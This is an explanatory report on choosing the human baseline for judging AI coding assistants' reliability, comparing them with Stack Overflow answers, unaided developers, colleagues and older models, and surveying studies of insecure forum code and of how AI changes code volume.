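# Choosing the right human baseline when judging the reliability of AI assistants

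## What a human baseline is and why it changes the verdict

A human baseline is the measured performance of people, or of material that people wrote, that someone uses to judge an AI system. This report covers AI assistants, which are language-model programs, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answer questions or write code, either in conversation or as agents that edit files and run commands on their own. All of them make mistakes, but so do people on the same tasks, and a user who gives up the assistant goes back to another source of answers, which has its own error rate.

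Whether an AI assistant seems reliable enough depends on what it is compared with. Suppose 5% of an assistant's answers contain code with a security flaw. Anyone who demands flawless code will reject it. If the user would otherwise have copied code from a web forum, where 10% of snippets have the same kind of flaw, the assistant passes, because over 200 tasks it introduces 10 flaws and the forum 20. If a skilled developer would otherwise have written the code and a colleague reviewed it, with flaws remaining in 2% of such changes, the assistant fails, because that process leaves only 4 flaws in 200 tasks. These figures are invented, and real rates are harder to determine for both the assistant and the human alternatives.

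So it matters a good deal who is in the baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI systems with human cognitive abilities, recommends testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would do the same tasks as the AI under the same conditions, including instructions, response format and tools. That seems sensible for comparing AI with human ability in general. It would be an odd baseline for code, since most of those adults cannot program. An assistant could easily beat them and still do worse than whatever a working developer relies on now.

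*Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) says that a comparison has to specify its human reference population. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities, includes part of this in a checklist, which says a report should give the number of human participants and any important differences between their test and the AI's. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a framework for documenting AI evaluations, describes a more modest use for human scores, which is to indicate how difficult a task is and how much room for improvement remains.

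None of these documents shows what a particular user would have relied on without the assistant, or what errors that would have involved. This is the counterfactual baseline. A human baseline helps with a decision to the extent that it resembles the counterfactual one. For code, the user would often have copied an answer posted on a website years ago by someone who never took a test.

### How a forum answer comes about

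The website is very often Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky launched in 2008. Someone posts a specific problem, other users write answers for free, and the page stays public for anyone who has the same problem later. By June 2025 the site had received more than 24 million questions and 36 million answers. By June 2026 the number of new questions per month had fallen more than 99% from its 2014 peak, so a visitor now mostly finds old answers.

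Stack Overflow users earn reputation points when others value their posts, and those with enough points can vote answers up or down. Stack Overflow describes an upvote as a sign that a post is interesting, well-researched and useful, and a downvote as a sign of the opposite. In September 2021 it began sorting answers strictly by score by default, so readers see the highest-scoring answers first. Votes also attract more votes to some degree because, as Skeet (2009) observed in *Reasons for voting on questions and answers*, an answer with a couple of votes is more likely to be read than one with none. A high score is therefore evidence that many people found an answer useful, but weaker evidence that many people examined it independently.

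Before that change, an accepted answer appeared first regardless of its score. Stack Overflow's *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?* explains that acceptance means the answer worked for the person who asked. It also notes that some askers never return to accept an answer, and that those who do may leave the mark in place after a better answer arrives. Neither votes nor acceptance is a security check. An asker may accept code because it makes a page load, even if an attacker could exploit it.

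Answers can also improve over time. Stack Overflow's *Why can people edit my posts?* invites users to correct minor mistakes and add updates, and the site keeps a public history of every revision. On established sites in the Stack Exchange network, to which Stack Overflow belongs, users with fewer than 2,000 reputation points can only suggest edits to other people's posts.

For two weeks in spring 2021, Stack Overflow (2021) logged every copy command on its pages. One in four visitors copied something within five minutes of opening a question, and the total came to about 40.6 million copies. Of the copies from answers, 52.4% came from answers that nobody had accepted, though accepted answers averaged more copies each (seven, against five). The log doesn't show how much of the copied text ended up in working software, but it does suggest that a baseline of only accepted answers would leave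 out about half of what people copy from answers.

Copied code also stays the same when the original answer is corrected. The software researcher Baltes points out that a developer who pastes a snippet without a link to its source cannot go back to the thread for a corrected version when problems appear. The fair comparison for an assistant is therefore the pasted version, which may be worse than the one now online.

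### How an assistant produces an answer

An AI assistant composes each answer rather than choosing from a stock of finished ones. It uses a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which developers first adjust the model to predict huge amounts of existing text and code, then train it further to favour answers that people rate highly or code that passes tests. Many assistants can also search the web, and an agent can run the code it has written, read the error message and try again before the user sees anything.

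This process produces fluent text that may not be correct. In its policy on AI-generated posts, Stack Overflow asks users not to draft posts with such tools because the output may seem plausible but vary in quality, down to completely wrong.

In a comparison of reliability, how many people have seen an answer seems to matter as much as whether a person or an assistant wrote it. Thousands of people may have read a popular forum answer, and any of them could have posted a correction. An assistant writes a new answer for one user, so nobody has voted on it, and the same question may produce different code tomorrow. But the assistant's answer fits the user's own program, and an agent may already have tested it there, which no forum author could do for a stranger.

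Human and machine sources also overlap. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 83% of respondents search online for answers and 70% ask an AI, and the company says chatbots and AI search summaries still draw on its users' answers. AI text can also end up in human answers. Stack Overflow banned AI-generated content in 2022, but the ban does not guarantee that every later post is human work. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* reports that elsewhere in the network, the company has tried out AI-written answers that stay hidden until the community has verified and edited them. Older posts are probably the safest choice for a purely human baseline, though more of their code is outdated.

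### Errors, weaknesses and vulnerabilities

A phrase like "a security flaw in 5% of answers" can refer to several different things. An error is anything in an answer that is wrong for the task: a false statement, code that does not run, or code that runs and gives the wrong result. A weakness is narrower. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines it as a condition in software, firmware, hardware or a service that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw, resulting from a weakness, that someone can actually exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. (The phrase "exploitable vulnerability" only makes the condition explicit.)

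The glossary belongs to the Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, a public list of weakness types that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, created in 2006. Fasold, writing for MITRE, reports that the list has grown to nearly 1,000 entries. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*, a glossary entry from an open-source security foundation, explains that each type has a number, such as CWE-89 for SQL injection, while a publicly known vulnerability in a specific product gets a CVE identifier. A study that counts CWEs in code snippets therefore counts types of flaw, without showing that an attacker could exploit them.

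SQL injection shows the difference between working code, a weakness and a vulnerability. Suppose a snippet for an online shop's search box builds a database command by pasting in the visitor's words unchanged. A search for "blue kettle" returns the right kettles, so the code does what the person who requested it wanted. It still has a weakness, because a visitor who types a fragment of a database command can change what the database does. On a public site, that weakness is likely to be a vulnerability. In a script that its author runs once, on private data, with a search term fixed in advance, no attacker can reach it.

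Context can even determine whether code has a weakness at all. In MITRE's example, a crude random choice is good enough for picking a greeting message but not for generating a strong cryptographic key. Other faults, such as a buffer overflow (writing data past the end of the memory set aside for it), are wrong in any context. Snippets in forum answers and assistants' short replies usually come without their context, so the severity of any faults in them is hard to judge.

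Static analysis, which uses a program to check code for flaws without running it, has the same problem. It makes large comparisons practical because the program can check thousands of answers. It produces a list of findings, which are places where the code matches a pattern that the tool associates with a weakness. A finding may not be an error, because the code may do exactly what the task required. It may not be a weakness either, because the tool may have missed a line that makes the input safe. Even if the weakness is real, an attacker may have no way to reach it. Tools also miss flaws, and MITRE notes that those in business rules may escape automatic analysis because they produce no clear errors in the code. For example, if a shop lets customers apply the same discount twice, a tool can't determine from the code whether the owner objects.

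A false positive is a finding that doesn't correspond to a real weakness, and a missed flaw is a real weakness that produces no finding. In the following invented example, a tool scans 1,000 answers from each of three sources and detects 80% of the real weaknesses in each set.

| Source | Answers with a real weakness | Share of clean answers the tool flags wrongly | Correct findings | False positives | Missed flaws | Total findings |
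|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 50 | 4% | 40 | 38 | 10 | 78 |
| Forum A | 100 | 4% | 80 | 36 | 20 | 116 |
| Forum B | 50 | 8% | 40 | 76 | 10 | 116 |

For the assistant, the tool reports a rate of 7.8% when the true rate is 5%, and nearly half of its findings are false. The comparison with the forums is more troubling, because both forums show 116 findings even though Forum A has twice as many weak answers as the assistant and Forum B has the same number. Forum B looks worse than the assistant only because the tool raises more false alarms there, which could easily happen if the forum's snippets were incomplete. Using the same tool on both sides is not enough to make a comparison fair. Somebody also has to check by hand a sample of the findings and a sample of the answers without findings.

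### Three questions that people run together

People who ask whether an AI assistant is reliable are usually asking three questions at once. The first is how good the assistant is, which a well-run test can answer with an error rate on a stated set of tasks. The second is whether it is better than the alternative, which also requires an error rate for whatever the user would actually have turned to instead. The third is whether it is good enough to use with a given amount of checking, which depends on how many errors the checking removes and how much harm the remaining ones would do.

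Whether an assistant beats a human baseline is a separate question from whether it is good enough for the task. An assistant with flaws in 5% of its answers may be better than forum snippets, yet both may be unfit for writing a bank's login page without review. Another assistant may be worse than an expert colleague but adequate for renaming a folder of holiday photos, provided the user has a backup and checks the result.

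Working developers seem to base their trust in AI mostly on whether they can check its output. When Stack Overflow (2026) asked about trust in AI output, 48.0% of about 14,300 respondents said they trust it when they can easily verify it, and only 6.6% said they trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions. These answers describe when people are willing to accept errors, but they are weak evidence of how often errors occur.

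Mixing up the questions leads to two opposite mistakes. One is to condemn an assistant for faults that the alternative shares. A company that bans an assistant after finding SQL injection in its output gains nothing if its developers go back to pasting forum code with the same weakness at the same rate, and its software may become less secure if they check the pasted code less carefully. The other is to excuse the assistant because people also err. That excuse is incomplete without saying which people err, how often, and who would have checked their work. It also does little for customers whose records leak, since they chose neither the assistant nor the forum. If both fall short of what the task needs, the remedy is more review or a different way of doing the job.

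## Naming the decision and what would happen without the assistant

What would have happened without an assistant depends on the decision that the comparison is for, so that decision has to be named first. For a programmer deciding where to look for code that reads dates from a spreadsheet, the alternative to the assistant may be a Stack Overflow page. Her employer, deciding whether to pay for the assistant, has to compare it with everything she and her colleagues do now, which probably already includes using some AI. When the employer considers a newer model next year, the alternative will be the model it already has.

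The decision also determines which AI assistants the baseline should include. A developer who loses access to one assistant will usually switch to another, so the baseline for judging a single product needs to include other assistants. Judging whether AI as a whole has made software less secure requires a baseline without any assistants, which nobody can observe any longer.

### The candidate alternatives

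The top forum answer is the easiest alternative to measure, because the answers are public and the site ranks them. Researchers can collect the highest-scoring answer to each of 1,000 questions and assess how good the forum's most visible answers are. This comparison is right for a user who would have searched, found a matching question and used the top answer. It overstates how much the forum would have helped a user whose problem has no good match there, because a sample of top answers leaves out unanswered questions and failed searches.

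People often paste something other than the top answer. They may copy an answer that nobody accepted or a version that someone later corrected, and they also drop or change lines to make the code fit. Researchers can study what people copied by searching finished software for code that matches forum answers, although they will miss snippets that developers rewrote heavily or threw away after a failed test. This baseline suits a user who would have pasted the code and moved on, but it is too low for one who would have read the forum answer for the idea and then written something better.

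Testing the user unaided, with manuals but no forum or AI, shows how much the assistant adds to that person's own skill. This baseline is realistic when workplace rules exclude outside help, or when the problem is so specific to a company's code that no public page covers it. It can mislead when the assistant lets people attempt things they would never have tried alone. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. One interviewee, a backend engineer who usually works on the parts of a program that users don't see, had built a complex user interface with Claude and said it would have been impossible otherwise, at least on time. Alone, such a person might well produce an interface full of faults, but the realistic alternative was a specialist or no interface.

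An expert colleague is a much more demanding comparison, and often a realistic one. When Stack Overflow asked developers in 2026 where they look for specific answers, 72% named the people they work with, ahead of the code itself (63%) and documentation (60%). Employees at Anthropic said they had begun going to Claude first with questions they used to take to colleagues, so there the assistant was replacing a person who knew the project. A colleague may also ask why the user wants the code at all. But the comparison is too strict if the colleague would have been busy, or if there is no colleague. In the Stack Overflow survey, 10.5% of respondents who gave their organisation's size worked alone.

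For a company that already has an assistant, the natural alternative is the same user with an older AI model. Comparing the two models shows what an upgrade changes, but not whether either is better than people. The test should give users some time with each model, because those who know the older one have learned where it tends to go wrong. If the supplier is about to withdraw the older model, the company can't keep it and should compare the new model with other products.

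Sometimes, without the assistant, nobody would do the task. The baseline then contains no errors and no benefit, and every flaw in the assistant's work is an additional flaw. But leaving work undone can also cause harm. Anthropic's engineers listed testing among the useful but tedious jobs they now do with Claude, and an untested program may contain more undetected flaws than the tests would introduce.

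Most decisions cover many tasks, so the counterfactual baseline is usually a mixture of the alternatives people would have used. In an invented example, a team sends 100 requests to its assistant. Without it, the developers would have used forum snippets for 50 of them, with flaws in 10%, written the code for 30 unaided, with flaws in 6%, and asked a senior colleague about 20, with flaws in 2%. That makes 5, 1.8 and 0.4 flawed results, or 7.2 altogether. An assistant with a flaw rate of 8% is therefore better than the forum but worse than the mixture it replaces. The baseline depends on both the error rates and the share of tasks handled each way. Those shares probably vary with difficulty, because people are more likely to ask a colleague about a hard problem.

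It is hard to find out what share of users would have chosen each alternative without the assistant. Asking them is easy, but they have to imagine what they would have done. An employer could withhold the assistant from a random group of staff and watch what they do, though some might quietly use a private account. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) faced a similar problem in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* when they measured how AI tools affect developers' output. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, because many people who seem not to have adopted AI by now may be using it privately.

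### Which alternative fits which decision

| Decision | Alternative to compare with | Baseline that would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A user chooses a source for one answer | Whatever that user would turn to next, such as a forum snippet, a manual or a colleague | An expert whom the user could not have asked |
| A team adopts an assistant | The team's present mix of sources and tools, including private use of AI | The team's best developer, working with unlimited time |
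| A company replaces one model with another | The current model, with the same users and the same checks | Forum answers, or people without AI |
| A regulator permits a use | What the affected people would get after a refusal, including no service or an unapproved tool | The best human service, if few people can get it |

The regulator's case is the most complicated, because a refusal affects people differently. Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to let AI agents update the software that pharmacies use to check prescriptions. If it refuses, a large chain will keep paying engineers to write and review the updates, but a small pharmacy with no engineers may leave old software in place, even with known flaws. The agent might be worse than the chain's engineers and better than leaving the old software in place, so an average of the two alternatives would fit neither pharmacy. It would make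 more sense to judge the agent separately for each group, and then decide how much better than that group's alternative it must be, or how much worse it may be.

### What developers turn to now

*Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Stack Overflow received 969 new questions in September 2026. In March 2014, its busiest month, it received 207,169. AI is only part of the reason. The monthly number had already fallen to 109,120 by November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and users have long complained about a harsh tone and about moderators who close questions quickly. The number then fell much faster, to 17,915 in December 2024. *Questions Humans Still Ask* (Poleg) adds that a moderators' strike in 2023 and changes to the site's policy on AI content also happened in this period, so we can't attribute all of the later decline to AI either.

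The counts for single months are a little unstable. In August, PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gave 1,076 questions for June and 1,442 for July, but by late October Cornelißen's query returned 1,705 and 1,175 for the same months. The database also leaves out deleted questions, and moderators and users have had longer to delete older ones, so the real decline is probably larger than the counts show. Neither problem changes the overall trend. The site once received more than two million questions a year, and in 2025 it received 108,981.

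Developers' use of AI tools rose over the same years, from 44% of respondents to Stack Overflow's annual survey in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025 (*A look back before we look forward*, 2026). Stack Overflow changed the wording of the question in 2026, so the newest answers are hard to compare with the earlier ones, but 73% of respondents who use coding assistants or agents said they do so every day.

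Stack Overflow's surveys are not random samples. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), the company promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, and people who use Stack Overflow often are more likely to see it. A baseline drawn from these surveys would therefore probably overstate how many developers still rely on the forum.

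In late 2026, a forum baseline hardly describes anyone's alternative for a new problem. Stack Overflow now receives about a thousand new questions a month, down from several thousand a day. The baseline is more plausible for problems that old answers already cover, since most developers still search online and the count of new questions doesn't include visits to the archive. The 2026 survey suggests that this habit is changing too: 64% of respondents visit Stack Overflow less for simple questions, while 16% visit more to check the sources of AI answers. When developers use the forum to check AI answers, it is part of the process that includes the assistant and helps to catch the assistant's errors.

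Stack Overflow disputes that it is in terminal decline. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow: 'Reports of Our Death are Greatly Exaggerated'* (2026) quotes a statement from the company's senior vice president of community, who said that people now reach the same knowledge differently, often through AI tools. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the point about access seems right. It also weakens the case for treating the forum as an alternative to the assistant, because a developer may get a forum answer either way.

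A forum baseline is still useful for some people. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (April 2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other working professionals, found that 21% used neither agents nor other AI-assisted technology at work. If one of them is thinking of starting, the assistant may be replacing old forum answers. The baseline also helps in judging whether assistants write better or worse code than the code people copied from forums in, say, 2018, much of which is presumably still running.

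Newly posted forum questions make a poor sample for either purpose. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes how forums may become more specialised as they shrink, if routine questions keep moving to AI tools. An assistant has probably already failed to answer many of the questions people still post. Testing an assistant on these questions would make it look worse than it is in ordinary use. It would also make the human answers look better, because the people who remain on the forums are answering the questions that most need a person.

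For most developers who already use AI, the most likely alternative to a given assistant is another assistant, perhaps along with a search or a question to a colleague. Even a correct finding that the assistant beats Stack Overflow may therefore not help them much in deciding whether to use it.

### Work that would not otherwise exist

Some of the work assistants do would otherwise not be done by anyone, so there is no human alternative to compare it with. Anthropic's employees estimated that this was true of 27% of their Claude-assisted work. They mentioned interactive dashboards, documentation, and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. In the company's usage data, 8.6% of tasks in Claude Code, its coding agent, were "papercut" fixes, small improvements that people say they would normally put off.

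The 27% is a rough figure. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked what share of current work with Claude "wouldn't have happened otherwise", and explained that this meant no one would have done it. That wording sensibly excludes work that a colleague would have picked up. But respondents chose from five bands, the lowest running from 0 to 20%, so someone with almost no extra work gave the same answer as someone with nearly 20%. They were also guessing about their own behaviour, worked at the company that makes Claude, and were using the models of summer 2025. The share could be quite different at a bank, or at Anthropic today.

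Even so, with a share of that size, an assistant that has a lower error rate than people can leave a company with more errors. Suppose 100 assisted tasks include 27 that nobody would otherwise have done, and suppose people make errors in 10% of tasks and the assistant in 8%. Without the assistant, people would have completed 73 tasks with 7.3 errors. With it, those 73 tasks contain 5.8 errors, but the 27 new ones add 2.2, for a total of 8. To keep the total from rising, the assistant's error rate would have to be 7.3% or lower.

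Whether that result is bad depends on how useful the extra work is and what its errors can damage. A wrong colour on a dashboard that one researcher looks at matters little. A flaw in a new payment page is serious even if there are few other flaws. Comparison with undone work is also least favourable to the assistant in this case, because customers faced no risk from the page before it existed.

### More code can mean more errors

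The same effect appears when an assistant increases the amount of code for any reason. Let V₀ and e₀ be the volume of work and its error rate without the assistant, and let V₁ and e₁ be the same quantities with it. The total number of errors rises if V₁ × e₁ is greater than V₀ × e₀, or equivalently if e₁/e₀ is greater than V₀/V₁. If volume doubles, the error rate has to halve to keep the total the same.

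Demirer and colleagues provide the best available estimate of how much volume rises. They followed more than 100,000 developers, combining public records from GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, with Microsoft's internal data on the use of AI tools. Their main measure was the number of commits, which are sets of related changes that a developer saves together. Tools that complete code as the developer types raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work by themselves brought it to 180%. But the number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, which are packaged versions that others can use, rose by only 30%.

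The error rate that would keep total errors level therefore depends heavily on what you count. The right-hand column below applies the formula to Demirer and colleagues' estimates for developers who adopted all three kinds of tool.

| Unit of work | Volume compared with before | Error rate per unit that keeps the total level |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 6% of the old rate |
| Commits | 2.8 times | 36% of the old rate |
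| Pull requests (changes submitted for merging) | 2.5 times | 40% of the old rate |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | 67% of the old rate |
| Releases | 1.3 times | 77% of the old rate |

Counting lines is probably too harsh, since an agent can write long-winded code or files it later deletes. Releases are closer to what can hurt users, but they may be too lenient a unit, because a release with more code than before can contain more flaws. An assistant that halved the flaws per commit would still fail on the commit row, which requires a 64% cut. The effect on users would depend on how many of the extra commits reached a release. A company that publishes a falling error rate for its AI-written code should therefore also publish the volume of that code.

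There are good reasons not to turn this into a count of new vulnerabilities. The study is observational, and its matching reduces but does not eliminate the risk that developers who adopt AI were about to become busier anyway. It measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, and doesn't cover software that companies write for internal use. Its evidence from app stores also suggests that much of the additional software reaches few people, and a weakness in an app that nobody opens does little harm, at least until somebody reuses the code. The number of new apps rose, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not grow in any of the four marketplaces Demirer and colleagues examined.

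The error rate is enough for one person with one question. Volume also matters to a company that has to fix the flaws and find people to review the additional code, and to a regulator responsible for everyone the software affects.

### A person with AI against a person without it

Many tests give the same tasks to an AI and to people, each working alone, and compare the scores. In everyday use, the choice is often between a person working with the assistant and the same person working without it. The programmer with the spreadsheet, for example, will read the assistant's code, perhaps run it, and decide whether to keep it.

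In *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (2025), Haupt and Brynjolfsson called for more "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. They argue that such tests can be more realistic and demanding than existing ones, and that they directly measure whether a system is helpful and whether people can understand it. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues made a similar case in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026). They worry mainly that tests of AI working alone give developers the implicit goal of replacing people, and they expect tests of human–AI teams to lead to better results for society.

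Those are largely arguments about what kind of AI companies should build. Even apart from them, someone choosing a baseline has a reason to prefer the joint test, because the separate scores don't determine the joint one. Suppose a person working alone gets 20 tasks in 100 wrong and the assistant alone gets 10 wrong. If the person corrects 6 of the assistant's errors and leaves its correct answers alone, the pair gets 4 wrong. If the person corrects none of them and overrules 5 correct answers, the pair gets 15 wrong, which is better than the person alone but worse than the assistant alone. Testing the person and the assistant separately would show 20 errors and 10 errors in both cases.

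The result also depends on who the person is. A security engineer at Anthropic described one of Claude's solutions as "really smart in the dangerous way", something a talented junior engineer might propose and only an experienced user would recognise as a problem. A joint test with senior engineers would provide little evidence of what happens when beginners use the same assistant, so the people in the test have to resemble the people who will use it.

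One objection to testing a person and an AI working together is that agents increasingly work without a person at each step. Demirer and colleagues include a class of tools that carry out a task without a developer's oversight. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 59% of respondents used agents at work, up from 31% in 2025. Anthropic found that Claude Code was completing about 20 actions before it needed human input, compared with about 10 six months earlier. If people hand over a task in the morning and look at the result in the afternoon, the test measures a way of working that they have given up.

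That reply is right about the individual steps, but people are still involved in the process. In the April survey, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% stopped them from making changes to systems without approval. More than half of the Anthropic employees said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Even the most independent agents Demirer and colleagues studied produce pull requests that a person must review before merging. People are now involved mostly at the beginning, to set the task, and at the end, to approve the result.

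The comparison should include people at every step where they will be involved in practice. For an agent that prepares a code change on its own, this means comparing the agent's change with a developer's change, both after the usual review. If a company plans to merge agents' changes without review, it should test the AI alone, but compare it with the whole process it replaces, including a colleague's review. Agent use has nearly doubled in about a year, so a team should also check its own logs before assuming that its reviewers still read what they approve.

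## How often human answers and copied snippets are wrong

Published flaw rates for code on Stack Overflow range from about 2% to 70%. Much of this range comes from differences in the code researchers examined, the flaws they looked for, the detectors they used, and whether they counted posts or finished programs. These choices also determine which figures could serve as a baseline for an AI assistant.

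### Posted, copied and finished code

Suppose 10 of the 100 snippets on a forum have a security flaw, so the flaw rate per posted snippet is 10%. Developers paste snippets from the forum 1,000 times. Some of the flawed ones are popular, so 200 of the pastes contain a flaw, and the rate per copied snippet is 20%. The developers fix 50 of those pastes. The other 150 end up in 150 different apps out of 2,000, so the rate per finished app is 7.5%. These numbers are invented, but real studies of the same forum can differ just as much because they count different things.

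An assistant's raw answers are most like posted snippets, because nobody has selected or repaired them yet. For a user who would otherwise have pasted forum code, the error rate per copied snippet is closer to the error rate they would have faced without the assistant, because it gives more weight to the answers people use. The error rate per finished product also depends on the product's size and on what developers repaired, so it is comparable only with the rate for finished products that people made with an assistant.

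### Insecure code in Android apps

In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues examined both code posted on Stack Overflow and finished apps. They collected the site's Android threads as of March 2016 and kept the snippets that call a security library, for example to encrypt data or set up a secure connection. This left about 4,000 snippets, 3,834 of them distinct. Reviewers labelled the 1,360 distinct snippets from answers by hand and judged 420 of them insecure. The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels and used it to label the 2,474 distinct snippets from questions, based on the words in the code. Altogether, they classed 1,161 of the 3,834 snippets (30.3%) as insecure.

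They then searched 1,305,820 free apps from Google Play for matching code. They found security-related snippets in 200,672 apps (15.4%), and 196,403 of those (97.9%) contained at least one insecure snippet.

Rates of 30% and 98% can both be right because one is a share of posted snippets and the other is a share of apps. A single insecure snippet, one of the 3,834 counted, matched code in 180,388 apps, nine-tenths of those with security-related forum code. It puts empty functions in place of the code that checks a server's certificate, the digital document that proves the server's identity. The app then accepts any certificate, so an attacker who controls the connection can read or alter the traffic.

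Without that snippet, the share of apps with an insecure snippet would fall from 97.9% to somewhere between 37% and 60%. The other insecure snippets appeared in 43,941 apps, and secure snippets that really dealt with security appeared in about 73,800. The exact share among apps with either kind depends on how many contain both. Of all the apps Fischer and colleagues examined, 15.0% contained an insecure snippet, so the 97.9% does not describe Android apps in general.

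It is also unclear how many of these apps' developers copied from Stack Overflow. The matching program normally compares the structure of the code, but empty functions have no structure, so for the most common snippet it could compare only the functions' names. An app would also have matched if its developer had taken the same empty check from a blog or written it unaided. Far more apps matched a snippet from a question (198,347) than one from an answer (40,786), and the code in a question is often code that somebody had already written. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that a third source could have supplied both the forum and the apps. They think copying from Stack Overflow is more likely, because the site is popular and because snippets with more views turned up in more apps. Wherever the code came from, the result is strong evidence that human developers often disabled this check, but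 weaker evidence about how forum answers affected their apps.

### Why other samples give other rates

*How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (Chen, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) found a higher rate among Java answers about security. The researchers judged 644 of 1,429 answers (45%) insecure. The rate was also 45% among accepted answers (239 of 536). The worst topic was SSL/TLS, the technology behind secure web connections, where 355 of 505 answers (70%) were insecure.

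The sample probably explains part of the difference from the 30% in the Android study. Chen and colleagues could not read all 25,855 snippets that seemed to concern security, so they examined only code that appeared at least twice on the site. Insecure code had more duplicates than secure code (an average of 3.8 copies per group, compared with 3.0), so a sample of duplicates contains more of it. Their criteria were also stricter in places. They counted SHA-1, an outdated method of computing a digital fingerprint, as insecure for signatures and passwords, while Fischer and colleagues accepted it.

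Both studies looked at code that calls security libraries, where a small mistake easily becomes a security flaw. In *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples*, Verdi, Sami and colleagues (2019) instead examined C++ code on any subject, provided that a project on GitHub linked to the answer. Reviewers read one copy of each of the 2,056 distinct snippets and found 99 vulnerable, a rate of 4.8%. The paper reports the 99 as a share of 72,483 snippets, which would be 0.14%, but that total includes many copies of the same code because the dataset stores a post's code again whenever somebody edits the post.

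Even that figure depends a lot on who reviewed the cases. The three main reviewers scored 0.26 for agreement before discussing their verdicts, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A larger group then settled the cases by majority vote. The most common label was "bad coding practices", which covers carelessness as well as flaws an attacker could use.

Verdi and colleagues also looked for the flawed code on GitHub. They found 2,859 files that linked to the 69 answers containing it, though a file with a link does not necessarily contain the flaw. Of the 287 files they checked, 253 still had the flaw and developers had corrected it in the other 34. The researchers reported 174 cases to the projects, and 15 developers replied. None disputed the weakness, but eight left the code unchanged because they said it would never be exposed online. If they were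 right, their programs had a weakness but no vulnerability. Verdi and colleagues consider it dangerous to assume the code will never be exposed, since somebody may reuse it elsewhere.

Secure code can still be unreliable. Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2018) studied the misuse of APIs, the functions that a library offers to other programs. A typical misuse is opening a file and never closing it, which can eventually make a long-running program fail. The researchers examined 217,818 posts that use 100 popular Java and Android APIs and found that about 31% may contain an API misuse, a figure Verdi and colleagues also report.

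*Are Online Code Examples Reliable?*, apparently an earlier draft of the same work, describes how the detector identified misuse. It searched millions of GitHub projects for the usual way to call each function, and flagged forum posts that did something else. For one function that writes to a file, it found 3,277 pieces of GitHub code, of which 1,425 handled possible errors and 1,245 closed the file afterwards, so it suggested both as correct patterns. More than half of the GitHub code also falls short of that standard, though some of it may handle the errors elsewhere. The 31% therefore doesn't show that forum code is worse than the code developers publish in their own projects. The draft also reported possible misuse in over 50% of a smaller sample of 31,801 posts, so the rate depends on the sample and the details of the detector.

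The rates so far are easier to compare when sorted by what they count.

| What the rate counts | Share with a flaw | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Posted snippets that call Android security libraries | 30.3% | Fischer and colleagues |
| Posted Java answers about security, duplicated code only | 45% | Chen and colleagues |
| Posts that use 100 popular Java and Android APIs | about 31% (possible misuse) | Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues |
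| Distinct C++ snippets from answers that GitHub projects link to | 4.8% | Verdi and colleagues |
| Finished Android apps with security-related forum code | 97.9% | Fischer and colleagues |
| All finished Android apps examined | 15.0% | Fischer and colleagues |

None of these figures is a flaw rate per copied snippet, which is what someone who pastes code would most like to know. The C++ sample comes closest, but it counts each distinct snippet once, no matter how many projects used it. Stack Overflow's 2021 log recorded how often code was copied, but not whether it was flawed.

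In Chen and colleagues' sample, 45% of the answers were insecure, and these had 36,508 views on average, compared with 18,713 for secure answers. If people copied code in proportion to views, about 62% of the copies would be insecure. This estimate is rough because each view is of a whole page, and the visitor may have copied a different answer from it. It does suggest that, for security code, insecure answers make up a larger share of what people copy than of what is posted.

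### Developers limited to one source

Studies of posts don't show how developers would use them. In *You Get Where You're Looking For*, Acar and colleagues (2016) asked Android developers to solve security-related programming tasks in a laboratory, using different sources of information. According to Verdi and colleagues, 54 students and professionals took part. Those who could use only Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those who had only the official documentation, but more of their code worked.

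This experiment is more useful for choosing a baseline than another count of bad snippets, because it measures what people produced after reading, choosing and adapting. No single source was best in every respect. An assistant whose code usually works but is often insecure might do better than the documentation on functionality but worse on security. Fischer and colleagues interpret the experiment as evidence that developers prefer working snippets to secure ones. That would fit the popularity of the empty certificate check, which makes an error message disappear.

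### Six studies repeated on newer data

People keep adding and editing Stack Overflow answers, so a rate from 2016 or 2018 may no longer hold. In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) reviewed 42 studies of the security or faults of Stack Overflow code and repeated six of them on newer data. Four of the six gave clearly different results. Jallow and Bugiel mostly attribute the differences to changes on the site, but their figures support this much better in some cases than in others.

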